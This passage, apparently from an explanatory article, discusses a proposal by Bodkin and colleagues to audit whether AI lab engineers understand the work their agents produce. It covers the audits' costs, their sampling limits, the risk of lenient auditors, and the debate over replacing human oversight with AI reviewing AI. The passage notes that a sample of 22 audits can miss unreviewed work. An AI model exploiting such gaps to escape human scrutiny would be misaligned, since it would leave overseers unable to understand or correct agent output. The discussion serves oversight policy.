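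| The meeting does not happen in time | The same restrictions as a failure, until it does |

One significant gap in a central part is enough to fail. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal. If the only expert on an important system leaves, the people who take over get about two months to show they understand it.

An engineer could pass these audits without reading every line, by testing the code thoroughly and questioning the agent, which makes audits more realistic than a return to full review. Someone who read all the code without understanding it could still fail. Audits do not replace the search for defects, because a team can understand its work well and still miss a flaw.

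The most obvious objection is cost. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two outside auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the lab's own time. That is about 52 hours per audit, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. A lab running 30,000 agents could easily afford this, but it would be a serious expense for an ordinary software company. Bodkin and colleagues recommend starting with the leading labs.

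The small number of audits also limits what they can find. If one piece of work in ten would fail, the chance that 22 random audits include at least one failure is 1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or about 90%. That is enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding, but a lab that produced 1,000 pieces of work could pass all 22 audits and still have dozens that nobody understood. Auditors can improve their chances of finding failures by choosing work that seems to have had little human attention.

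Auditors might also be lenient with a lab that pays them or controls their access. The proposed remedies are independent oversight and, eventually, auditors the lab does not choose. Engineers may fear being blamed for a pace of work their managers set, so the proposal forbids disciplining them for a failure. It is less clear how a lab would maintain a pause while a competitor continued working, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that binding rules for all labs would be the strongest answer.

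Bodkin and colleagues argue that labs should require human understanding until someone can demonstrate that automated oversight is safe, though some developers would object that it is becoming unnecessary because AI can review AI. People who accept the requirement may still doubt the test of whether staff understand what they approve. No lab has tried it, and a trial that found no gaps could mean either that staff understood their work or that the questions were too easy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes such a test.
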